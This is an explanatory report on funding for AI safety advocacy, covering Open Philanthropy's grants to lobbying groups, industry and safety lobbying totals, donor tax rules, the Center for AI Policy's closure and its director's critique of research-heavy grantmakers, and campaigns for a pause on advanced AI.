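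The 2025 post named Good Ventures as the donor, but tax records suggest the money came from the Action Fund, Open Philanthropy's own 501(c)(4). Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a list compiled from tax returns, includes a payment of $2,948,728 from the fund to ARI. The two amounts differ slightly, possibly because organizations often record money promised for later years at a discount. The payer matters because the Action Fund's grantees, unlike a private foundation's, may use its money for direct and grassroots lobbying, according to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*.

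It is harder to say how much of the $3 million counts as advocacy, because general support also pays for ARI's own policy researchers. Open Philanthropy recommended another $3 million over two years for the general costs of the similarly named Center for Responsible Innovation. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes that group's work as "issue promotion", policy research and educational programs. The two groups' total is $3 million if only 501(c)(4) grants count, might be $6 million if all work meant to change policy counts, and is less than $3 million if only time spent lobbying counts.

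The Action Fund's returns contain at least one AI grant that the 2025 post missed. A year before the ARI payment, the fund gave $341,660 for "AI policy" to IFP Action, which is linked to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It also gave $400,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for policy change related to advances in AI. These grants were much smaller than ARI's, and AI remained a minor interest of the fund. In the return that includes ARI, the grants that appear to concern AI total about $3.8 million, and ARI received more than three quarters of that.

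The fund gave far more to political work on other subjects. It gave a criminal justice group, the Accountable Justice Action Fund, $11.5 million one year and $6.4 million the next, according to Kindora. California YIMBY, which lobbies for more housing, received nearly $3 million, and a $3 million grant supported a California ballot initiative on pandemics. The fund's total expenses were $77.5 million in 2023 and $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Tuna was its president, and Moskovitz and Berger were among its directors.

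These records show that the funder had no general policy against paying for lobbying or 501(c)(4)s, and the ARI grant shows that it had no such policy for AI. It may still have set a higher bar for AI advocacy or had a rule against particular kinds of it. ARI worked with both parties and covered present-day harms as well as catastrophic ones. The 2026 post suggested that ARI's bipartisan approach may have made it acceptable. One grant to a relatively cautious group is weak evidence of how the funder would have treated a group demanding a ban.

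There is no clear public record of a later AI grant to a 501(c)(4). The 2026 post could not determine whether support for ARI continued after the two years. The latest tax return on ProPublica's page covers 2024 and may be incomplete, since the grants it itemizes total $16.8 million, less than a third of the fund's expenses. All of the critics' counts could therefore be missing grants from 2025 and 2026.

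Coefficient Giving has since put more effort into policy. In July 2026 it hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to oversee its American AI policy grants and government relations. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) said he was recruiting grantmakers and "policy entrepreneurs". Watney talked about building new institutions and having well-vetted ideas ready, which sounds closer to the work of think tanks than to protest or grassroots campaigns.

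### What companies and safety groups spent

Critics often compare the money for safety advocacy with what companies spend on lobbying. The 2026 post compared more than $100 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it called the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4). The newer filings show companies spending even more.

| Spender | Period | Federal lobbying |
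|---|---|---|
| Eleven large technology companies | 2025 | Over $105 million |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $4.95 million |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $2.99 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | $310,000 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | First half of 2026 | $2.22 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined | Third quarter of 2026 | About $7.5 million |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million |

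The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. The combined third-quarter total was 61 percent higher than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent more that quarter than any other big technology company. Anthropic was already spending more than the chipmaker Nvidia by the second quarter, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

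The headline comparison exaggerates the gap. Companies such as Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, competition and tax, and their totals cover all of their lobbying. The ratio is about 340 to 1 when eleven companies are compared with one nonprofit, but about 10 to 1 when only OpenAI is compared with it. The nonprofit side should also include several smaller groups and ARI, which the 2025 post credited with the largest team working on the issue. There seems to be no combined total for the nonprofits.

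Companies also don't all lobby for the same thing. POGO, a watchdog that investigates government, noted that some favor more oversight. Anthropic's lobbying can't simply be counted as spending against safety rules, but it can't be counted as spending for them either, because the company has its own business to protect. Even after these corrections, safety groups were heavily outspent on lobbying.

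Coefficient Giving's Action Fund also lobbies, but it is not clear whether any of its lobbying concerns AI. It filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 paid to a firm called Kyle House Group, according to Legis1 (2026). Neither report named an issue.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs favoring AI safety or tighter control of the industry spent $44.4 million in the 2026 midterms, while those aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million. The larger figure includes groups that draw on teachers' unions and Democratic donors and care more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. Much of the safety money came from Anthropic, an AI company, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of one network.

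Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the industry, more than $180 million. It counts money given to political groups, including money they had not spent, and it includes Anthropic among the industry donors. On either count, the critics' description of a safety movement with almost no political money was out of date by the end of 2026, at least for elections.

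### Why critics appeal to individual donors

The 2025 post estimated that restrictions on foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching programs kept about 38 percent of American giving from going to 501(c)(4)s. Individuals face no such restrictions, but they can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4)s from their taxes. The 2026 post included an attempt to show how much losing the deduction costs.

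Its example is a donor who earns $5 million and plans to give $1 million to a charity. Under rules that took effect in 2026, gifts up to 0.5 percent of a donor's income earn no deduction. For this donor that is $25,000, leaving $975,000 to deduct. The deduction saves at most 35 cents on the dollar, so the federal tax saving is $341,250:

$1,000,000 − 0.35 × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

The $1 million gift to the charity therefore costs the donor $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) only $658,750, because that gift earns no deduction. The switch is worthwhile only if each dollar does about 1.5 times as much good at the 501(c)(4) as at the charity. The critics believe it does, because so few other donors pay for lobbying, but the tax calculation is not evidence for this.

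For smaller gifts, the choice of group may not affect the donor's federal deduction. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 stays within the 0.5 percent threshold, so the gift earns no deduction whichever kind of group receives it. State taxes, or giving shares instead of cash, can change both results. The rules are confusing enough that Transformer, a publication on AI, corrected an article more than once after a reader pointed out mistakes about the tax treatment of political gifts.

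The 2026 post went further and called individuals the only donors without legal or reputational barriers. This leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported several 501(c)(4)s, including the Center for AI Policy. In a more damaging objection, a commenter said that nearly all advocacy groups that are ordinary charities were short of money too, even though foundations can fund them. If so, tax law explains only part of the shortage, and the large funders' preferences must explain much of the rest.

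Individuals also have trouble choosing where to give. Much lobbying happens in private, and a donor needs to know both AI and Washington to tell a useful group from a harmful one. The 2025 post offered to find an adviser for anyone giving at least $100,000, but could point other donors only to an informal group for sharing recommendations. ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers about the risk of human extinction, accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more. Some advisers preferred electoral giving. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, estimated that money for politicians and PACs did about five times as much good as money for the best 501(c)(4)s, though the 2026 post's author had not checked this estimate.

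*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that year's races by October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. The critics' appeals were probably not the main cause of this spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw the AI industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, raising money and backing candidates.

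## The Center for AI Policy and the charge of bias toward research

The Center for AI Policy began lobbying Congress for strict AI safety laws in June 2023 and ran out of money two years later. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, partly blamed the funders' staffing, arguing that most AI safety grantmakers come from research, find lobbying hard to judge, and therefore give too much to research. He made this complaint about five funders, including Open Philanthropy.

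### A licensing law for advanced AI

At its launch, the Center for AI Policy said it wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI". It proposed a federal authority that would license the most advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware they run on, and shut down development in a clear emergency. Developers would be strictly liable for extreme harms, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The center also told policymakers openly that it feared human extinction.

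The Center for AI Policy published a full draft of its proposed AI law in April 2024. A year later it published a revision that it hoped would appeal more to Republicans. The revised version relied mainly on private auditors, who would have to examine the most advanced systems before release. A small government office would check the audits and could block a release if they were inadequate. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales, and the largest data centers would have to verify their customers' identities. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue.

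The center did not campaign for a pause. Green-Lowe wrote that congressional staffers met talk of a ban with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, but took mandatory audits seriously and invited his team back. He did want the government to be able to impose a pause later, which it could not do quickly without first knowing who owned the chips and data centers.

### Two years in Congress

By May 2025 the center had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, according to Green-Lowe, though it never had more than ten full-time employees. It had also hosted 20 events, including one where 14 university teams came to Capitol Hill to show staffers the risks of AI.

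Three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to their AI bills. The edits included giving a safety office more power and keeping safety officials financially independent. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot judge how much the edits mattered.

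Some of the center's other work is easier to check. Three offices quoted the center in press releases for bills it had endorsed. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for labs to vet people who order synthetic DNA. The fear was that a terrorist could use AI to design a bioweapon and then order the parts by mail.

Green-Lowe said his team met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. The team's 406 meetings over two years average about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members. The pace had probably risen by the end, since the center had five or fewer employees for most of its first year. But even at twice the average pace, the team would have met only about 100 people a quarter, so the claim holds only if very few staffers handled AI.

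A former employee wrote that "we don't really know" how much impact the center had in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, the 2025 post that also estimated advocacy's small share of AI safety funding. The center was mostly building relationships that it hoped to use later, when a disaster or a mass movement pushed Congress to act. This made its work hard for a funder to evaluate, because the main benefit would come only if the center still existed when that happened.

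### How the money ran out

The center's first money came from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, a program that Lightcone ran with Jaan Tallinn as its main funder, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that the center receive another $288,000 of Tallinn's money (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Both of the center's known institutional grants therefore depended largely on Tallinn. The second would have covered just over two months of the center's costs at their 2025 level.

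Green-Lowe recalled that raising money was easy in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours finding a new employee and about one hour raising a year of that person's salary. By January 2025 he had built a team of ten, which cost about $1.6 million a year. Then funding fell by more than half, and by May the center had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly one more month.

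By then he had unsuccessfully sought money from eight sources:

- Open Philanthropy
- Longview Philanthropy
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- Macroscopic Ventures
- Manifund, a charity that runs a fundraising site
- MIRI
- the blogger Scott Alexander
- the grantmaker JueYan Zhang

Green-Lowe said that none of them could share a specific criticism of the center's work. Some said they had more promising options or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that the center was not a good use of money.

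The eight did not all turn down the center for the same reason, and Manifund may not have turned it down at all. Someone from Manifund replied that the charity had not spoken with the center before and was happy to pass on donations to it. MIRI's co-founder was calling for a halt to AI development, so MIRI is unlikely to have found the center too bold, but as a research institute it may have had little money to give away. Alexander had sat on the Survival and Flourishing Fund panel that recommended most of the center's 2024 grant. The fund's announcement gives only the panel's total, so it is unclear whether he had supported the grant and later changed his mind.

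In June 2025 the Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It kept running a network that trains young AI safety advocates and a confidential service that reviews draft bills, according to a notice from the center. The center later said that restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

### What its staff thought went wrong

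*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* blames both the center and its funders. People who knew the funding world told its author that the center's biggest mistake was probably hiring too fast. Some employees were in jobs that did not suit them, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A restructuring only partly helped. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue the center's mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The author would not blame a funder for counting that against the center.

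Thomas Larsen, a co-founder and the first chief executive, left in spring 2024, less than a year after the launch. Green-Lowe said Larsen had found political change harder than he expected. Larsen also thought the center was too weak to succeed in the short time he believed was left before superintelligence, and he wanted to do research and forecasting. Green-Lowe first said Larsen's departure was important information for donors but should not be decisive. He later agreed with a forum member that it was probably the main reason for the refusals, and said funders had relied on it far too heavily.

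Larsen's departure does not easily explain the sudden drop in the center's fundraising in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended its $288,000 after Larsen had left, and Green-Lowe remembered 2024 as a good year for fundraising. The departure may still have damaged the center's reputation slowly.

There is better evidence that donors had doubts about the center in particular. In the same 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.62 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another 501(c)(4), more than five times what it recommended for Green-Lowe's group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was clearly willing to pay for lobbying but preferred a different group, though the two groups may also have differed in how much money they could use. Its list of 2025 grants includes three advocacy groups that together received about $1.7 million, but not the Center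 for AI Policy, which may already have closed by then.

### Green-Lowe's argument

Green-Lowe made his case against the funders in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. It can be put in four steps:

1. US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate.
2. Advocates are in shorter supply, so another advocate would do more good than another researcher.
3. The people who decide on AI safety grants come mostly from research.
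4. They therefore fund too much research, because it is the work they know and like.

For the first step, Green-Lowe searched LinkedIn and the websites of organizations working on US AI governance to find their staff. He sorted people mainly by job title, so a "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He left out government employees, technical safety researchers and most people based abroad. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which he usually rounded down to 3 to 1.

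The ratio changes little under other reasonable choices. Green-Lowe left out his own ten employees because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all of them as advocates gives 3.1 to 1. He also left out the 22 employees of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting them as researchers gives 4 to 1. Some researchers also do a little lobbying, but Green-Lowe calculated that the ratio would still be almost 3 to 1 if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on it and was half as effective as a professional.

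He did not publish the list because some of the groups on it avoid presenting themselves as AI safety organizations. He offered to show it to people with a specific concern, but other readers cannot check how he classified anyone. Job titles can also be misleading, since a policy analyst at a think tank may spend much of the week briefing congressional staff.

### Whether advocates are the scarcer input

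Green-Lowe supported the second step by comparing policy research to surveying. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000 carpenters, because better planning makes all of them more productive, but if only two people are building, both should be swinging hammers. He thought policy research likewise did good mainly by making advocates more effective, and there were fewer than 60 advocates.

Green-Lowe also ranked work by how many steps it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Governments can change those incentives directly, for example by passing a law. Lobbying for the law is one step away, drafting it is two, commenting on someone else's proposal is three, and general theorizing is four. Theory helps only if someone turns it into a proposal, someone else drafts it, and a lobbyist takes the draft to a politician who acts on it. He listed 11 policy ideas that had stalled because nobody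 had drafted them in detail.

His meetings gave him some direct evidence that Congress lacked basic information that could be provided without new research. In December 2024, people in at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, a district office director asked him for materials explaining what a data center is.

But a headcount can't show which kind of worker is more valuable. The analogy assumes that research matters only when a lobbyist uses it, but AI companies, regulators and standards bodies may also read it. A paper can also be useful years later and to any number of people. Having too few hands for carpentry matters only if someone already knows what to build. One commenter who agreed with most of the argument still thought research was very important because the field did not yet have good enough answers.

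Green-Lowe replied that almost any AI safety law would be a major improvement, because the alternative was to let companies keep building unsafe systems. He argued that laws tend to pass when the news and a strong coalition favor them, and that small flaws in the text matter less than being ready. His argument depends on how bad a flawed law would be. Someone who thinks current proposals could do harm has a good reason to fund more research first.

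### The census of grantmakers

For the third step, Green-Lowe reviewed the public profiles of people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. To count as an advocacy expert, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading others to adopt a political position. Research at a Washington think tank did not count.

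He found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with incidental political experience, such as internships. Another 15 had backgrounds mainly in research, a category in which he also put a few recent graduates. He counted each borderline case as half an advocacy expert and half a researcher. Each person with incidental experience counted as 15 percent of an advocacy expert, and three of those ten also counted as half a researcher:

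Advocacy experts: 1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

Researchers: 15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

This gives 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert. The result depends heavily on the five borderline cases.

| How the five borderline cases count | Researchers | Advocacy experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half, as Green-Lowe counted them | 19 | 5 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Wholly as advocacy experts | 16.5 | 7.5 | 2.2 to 1 |
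| Wholly as researchers | 21.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 to 1 |

Researchers outnumber advocacy experts in every row, so the third step still holds. But the exact ratio means very little. The borderline group included a job that Longview had not yet filled, so Green-Lowe was partly guessing who would get it. If each entry counts equally, 16 of his 31 entries had at least some political experience and 15 had mainly done research.

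The census also missed people, because some advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund are anonymous. In the fund's 2024 round, only six of the 12 advisers agreed to be named. Green-Lowe gave everyone equal weight, although an Open Philanthropy grantmaker could influence far more money than a manager at a small fund.

Funders also consult outside political experts, whom the census left out. Green-Lowe discounted them for two reasons. Based on private conversations, he believed that many were junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who had recently moved to Washington. He also thought that a grantmaker could ignore a consultant without consequence, while overruling a manager might harm the grantmaker's career. Both reasons are plausible, but only the funders know whom they consulted and how often they took the advice.

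### Bias or correlation

The last step of the argument, which links funders' staffing to their grants, is the weakest. Green-Lowe noticed that funders employed about four researchers for every advocacy expert and had funded about three times as much research as advocacy. He thought the staffing imbalance was a very promising explanation for the funding imbalance. He argued that people like and understand those who share their profession, and that many grantmakers were friends with the researchers they funded. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that relying on its network could leave decisions to an insulated group.

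The two ratios could match for other reasons. AI safety began as a research field, so funders and the groups they support both recruit from a pool of mostly researchers. Green-Lowe himself thought the early focus on research had been right. The cause could also run the other way, because a funder that has already decided to support research will hire people who can judge it.

Staffing does not explain the center's own history very well either. Its fundraising collapsed between 2024 and 2025, but there is no sign that funders became more dominated by researchers in that time. Four of the eight sources that turned it down were not in the census. Open Philanthropy had recommended its grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation before it hired the governance expert whom Green-Lowe later welcomed.

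Still, some evidence suggests that a proposal's funding depends on who judges it. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, the main panel recommended $185,000 for the center, a panel focused on freedom recommended $64,000, and a panel focused on fairness recommended nothing. A final $39,000 came from an average of everyone's ratings. The three panels had different purposes and budgets, so their recommendations are weak evidence about researchers in particular.

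Green-Lowe also rated the Survival and Flourishing Fund above average for political expertise, and it was the only one of the five funders that supported his center. This is consistent with his theory, but equally consistent with the fact that Tallinn, who provided the fund's money, liked this kind of work. Five funders are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

A better test would be to have researchers and former lobbyists rate the same proposals without seeing each other's scores. If the lobbyists consistently rated advocacy higher, professional background would be affecting the ratings, though the funder would still have to decide which group was right. There seems to be no public record of any funder trying this.

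### Why funders might be wary of lobbying

Green-Lowe believed he had ruled out the objective reasons for preferring research, so he concluded that the preference was a bias that came from grantmakers' identities and relationships. But funders have some reasonable worries about lobbying, because bad lobbying can leave things worse than before, while a bad research project usually just wastes money.

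One worry is that lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* acknowledges this risk and says the center tried to avoid it by building relationships with both parties. It also argues that AI was entering politics anyway, so what mattered was whether careful advocates would reduce polarization or worsen it. This is a good reply to a funder that refuses to support any lobbying, but it does less to justify funding a particular group, since the funder still has to decide whether that group is careful enough.

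Lobbyists could also succeed in passing a bad law, which would be hard to undo because Congress rarely repeals laws. The center's former employee put the historical average at less than one full repeal per Congress. Green-Lowe had chosen to focus on Congress partly because federal laws tend to last, whereas a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order.

The former employee suggested sunset clauses, under which a law expires on a set date, or a requirement that Congress reauthorize the law periodically. Either would limit the damage from a mistake, but would also give up some of the permanence Green-Lowe wanted and give AI companies another chance to weaken the law at each renewal. The center's draft law did include provisions meant to make it easier to change the regulator in good faith.

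Some funders worried that a weak group would take up attention lawmakers could give to better ones. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. That estimate supports his case for more advocates, but it also means that each meeting takes a larger share of the time available to other groups. The center's former employee replied that meetings can increase interest in a subject, and mentioned a member of Congress who attended other AI safety events after the center's demonstration day.

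The center was probably too small to crowd out many other groups. At half an hour each, its 406 meetings took about 200 hours over two years, spread across Congress. It could have mattered more in the few offices that write AI bills, where a bad first impression might make a staffer less willing to meet the next group.

Donors may also have worried about the risk to themselves. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal who works in government relations, citing coverage in Politico, said that opponents had successfully tied AI safety lobbyists to their funders, which made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. The commenter did not know whether this risk had affected the center, and another commenter called it a poor reason to withdraw.

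One major donor did tell Green-Lowe that it tried to estimate how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe did not see why this counted against the center, since its proposed laws were less likely to pass than most but would do much more good. If a licensing law would do 20 times as much good as a modest bill, a group needs to raise its chances of passing by only a twentieth as much to have the same expected benefit. But changes that small are almost impossible to measure, so the donor's estimate depends mostly on how much it trusts the group.

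### What eight refusals reveal

When the center appealed to the public, one forum member warned donors about adverse selection, the risk that a group asks individuals for money because better-informed funders have already found something wrong with it. Funders have little reason to publish criticism, and the people who advise them often want to stay anonymous. The forum member suggested that donors give only if they knew why the funders had declined and disagreed with their reasons, knew enough to judge the group independently, or had little respect for the funders' judgment.

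Green-Lowe accepted that a funder might have good private reasons. He said he would probably have trusted a funder's judgment if it had told him whom the center had offended or why its policies were unrealistic, but none had done so. One donor who had considered the center a top choice in 2024 took a night to think about it and gave $10,000 anyway.

The warning was sensible, but eight refusals are weaker evidence than they first appear. Some of the funders told Green-Lowe that they had relied on what third parties said, and people in a small field talk to one another, so several refusals could come from the same critic or the same news about Larsen. Those refusals would then reflect a single opinion, which could be wrong.

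Some people told the former employee that the center's own mistakes explained its trouble, but none of them said it had done more harm than good. Their comments are the best indication of what the critics thought. As far as the former employee knew, every funder had at least looked briefly at the proposal. This suggests that funders found the center disappointing, not that they refused to consider lobbying at all.

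### Policy hires since 2025

Green-Lowe sent a draft of his complaint to all five funders a week before he published it. Several of them corrected factual errors, but he said none satisfactorily explained how they judged political work without political experts on staff. One grant manager warned that public criticism of this kind could make such experts harder to recruit.

Funders had already begun to hire for policy. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund the center, according to Green-Lowe. Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. Green-Lowe thought this was too little and should have happened before 2025, since AI regulation had been front-page news throughout 2023. He wanted Open Philanthropy to hire at least two more people with advocacy experience, and the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic to hire at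 least one each. He also asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund to recruit an adviser who knew Washington well.

Coefficient Giving made a more senior hire, Caleb Watney, in 2026. He came from a think tank, and Green-Lowe's census did not count think tank research as advocacy, so he might have been another borderline case. There seems to be no newer census, and no public count that shows whether these hires led to more grants for lobbying.

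Moskovitz has also begun to let people outside Coefficient Giving help decide where some of his money goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which bases its grants on ratings from a panel of outside advisers, names him as a funder alongside Tallinn in its 2026 grant list. The largest amount listed under his name, about $3 million, was for Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding in 2024.

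## Campaigns to pause AI development

The Center for AI Policy wanted the US government to be able to stop AI development in an emergency. Pause campaigners want to act before an emergency, through a binding international treaty against training more powerful general-purpose AI systems until someone knows how to keep them under control.

Three groups come up most often in the argument over funding. PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma set up an online chat server. The group has been a Dutch charity since February 2024, according to its *Legal Information*. PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, who used to research wild animal welfare. ControlAI started in Britain in late 2023 and has since expanded to the US, Canada and Germany.

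### Three ways to campaign for a halt

PauseAI relies on volunteers. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries. These groups held protests, met politicians and gave supporters a quick way to email them. PauseAI's leaders think lawmakers already hear good arguments about the dangers of AI but have no voters pushing them to act. They point to a conference they held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

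PauseAI US protests outside the offices of AI companies and lobbies Congress. In a 2024 fundraising appeal, Elmore said that most of the benefit would probably come from making moderate safety measures more acceptable, even if the treaty never happened. Her group welcomes anyone who wants a pause, whether they fear extinction, deepfakes or losing their job.

ControlAI concentrates on lawmakers. It tells them bluntly that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction, and asks them to sign a public statement. It tracks each step as a sales team would. According to ControlAI (2026), it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, and about half of those in the UK went on to support its campaign. It avoids other complaints about AI because it thinks a vague dislike of the technology leads to weak laws.

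PauseAI's leaders think politicians haven't acted because they face too little pressure, while ControlAI's leaders think it is because most politicians have never been told about the risks of AI. The difference matters to a funder because one employee can start briefing lawmakers within weeks, but a mass movement takes much longer to build.

### Their money

| | PauseAI | PauseAI US | ControlAI |
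|---|---|---|---|
| Main methods | Volunteer groups, protests, emails to politicians | Protests, letter-writing, lobbying | Briefing lawmakers, advertising, emails to politicians |
| Latest budget figures | Under $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026 | $290,000 to $300,000 a year, planned in late 2024 | Current budget unclear; seeks $50 million a year |
| Known funders | Individual donors | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund, individual donors | Unclear |

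All of PauseAI's work in its first three years cost about 0.1 percent of what the field's major funders gave in 2025. In an undated list of funding scenarios, PauseAI reported a bank balance of about €90,000 and said almost everyone was a volunteer. In mid-2026 its leaders warned that the money would run out in October. They needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. It is not clear whether they raised it, but Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that a PauseAI rally on November 21 drew around 1,000 people.

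PauseAI US also faced a funding shortage in late 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it several early grants but then left it out of the main round, and it had only enough money to last until the end of the year. One supporter responded by donating a bitcoin, then worth $90,000. Its largest institutional grant on record is a more recent $200,000 for raising public awareness, listed in Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026).

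### No documented refusal

There seems to be no public record of any of the three groups applying to Open Philanthropy or being turned down. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore presented her group's independence from AI companies and Open Philanthropy as a strength. Open Philanthropy may have refused a group privately, or the groups may have assumed they had no chance and never applied.

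Open Philanthropy came closest to giving an explanation in November 2024, when Muehlhauser wrote on lukeprog that his colleagues were very unsure how large the risks from AI were and what would reduce them. He said most of their AI money had therefore gone to training people and to basic knowledge, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". A pause is a specific intervention, so this approach would leave pause campaigns with little funding even without a rule against them. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Open Philanthropy had recommended its grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation three months earlier.

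The donor Michael Dickens wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) that Open Philanthropy preferred groups that behaved "respectably" and downplayed extinction, and did not want to fund any group that worked against AI companies. He was 80 percent confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy. As a rule of thumb, he would not give to anything it had funded.

Dickens's post includes a counterexample, the $9 million that Open Philanthropy had given to the Center for AI Safety. The center organized a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and drafted the first version of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the industry fought. However, it was not campaigning for a pause, and Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it by the end of 2024. When a commenter challenged his rule, Dickens said that as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had no explicit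 blacklist, and that the rule had made little difference because he had ended up judging groups by their work.

### The case for funding a halt

Dickens and PauseAI's leaders make roughly the same argument. They say researchers are unlikely to learn how to control superintelligence before companies build it, so the safest policy is to stop development. In their view, governments will do this only if the public makes them, so a funder that wants to prevent catastrophe is making a serious mistake if it ignores the groups organizing that pressure.

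Dickens tried to quantify the first step. He guessed that solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, would cost about $100 billion, and that the world would spend about $1 billion. He was so unsure of both figures that a donation to research still had some chance of determining whether alignment was solved. In his model, a donation to policy work was about three times as valuable as one to research. Under somewhat more pessimistic assumptions, policy work was over 1,000 times as valuable, but research was more valuable if the odds of solving alignment without government help were close to even.

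The model is more useful for showing what the conclusion depends on than for supporting it. Dickens had already chosen policy when he built the model, and he said he would have adjusted it if its result had contradicted his view. A funder that is more hopeful about alignment research can use the same model to justify funding research.

Dickens also addressed well-known objections to a pause itself. One is that China would continue developing AI. He replied that China was behind and seemed less interested in racing, and that treaties had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. Another is "hardware overhang", the worry that chips would pile up during a pause and allow a sudden leap when it ended. He answered that a pause would reduce demand for chips, and cited AI Impacts research that found no close match for this pattern in other industries. He accepted that governments might find a pause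 hard to lift, but thought the risk worth taking.

These replies are much stronger for a global pause than for one that binds only some countries. PauseAI's leaders agree, which is why they ask for a treaty. But neither PauseAI nor ControlAI has a tested way to influence the Chinese government. In mid-2026, PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia, and ControlAI was prioritizing the G7 because it was confident those countries could be influenced democratically.

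The following year, Dickens defended the idea more modestly in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), calling a global ban "a bad plan" that was less bad than the others. He didn't expect it to work and admitted that he had no strong argument for preferring it. He still planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, partly because nobody else was running its kind of letter-writing campaign. His donation makes sense if every option is poor and this one has very little money, but it doesn't show that a funder who estimates the odds differently is unreasonable.

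### Would public pressure bring a halt?

The public seems open to a pause. In an AI Policy Institute poll that Dickens cited, 56 percent of American voters said it would be good if AI progress slowed significantly, and 27 percent disagreed. But people who agree with a pollster may never think about the subject again. PauseAI's leaders accept this and say their job is to organize concerned people into a group of voters that politicians can count.

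Their best evidence that politicians need this is Bricmont's request, made in a single conversation. By their own account, countries agreed to an international moratorium on human cloning without a strong political constituency behind it, which is awkward for their case. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have so much to gain by continuing. That is plausible, but it also means that past international halts are weak evidence about whether mass pressure can produce one against such incentives.

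ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* estimates that a yearly budget of $50 million would give the group about a 10 percent chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence, and that $500 million a year would give it about 30 percent. On those figures, each percentage point costs an average of $5 million a year for the first $50 million and $22.5 million a year for the next $450 million.

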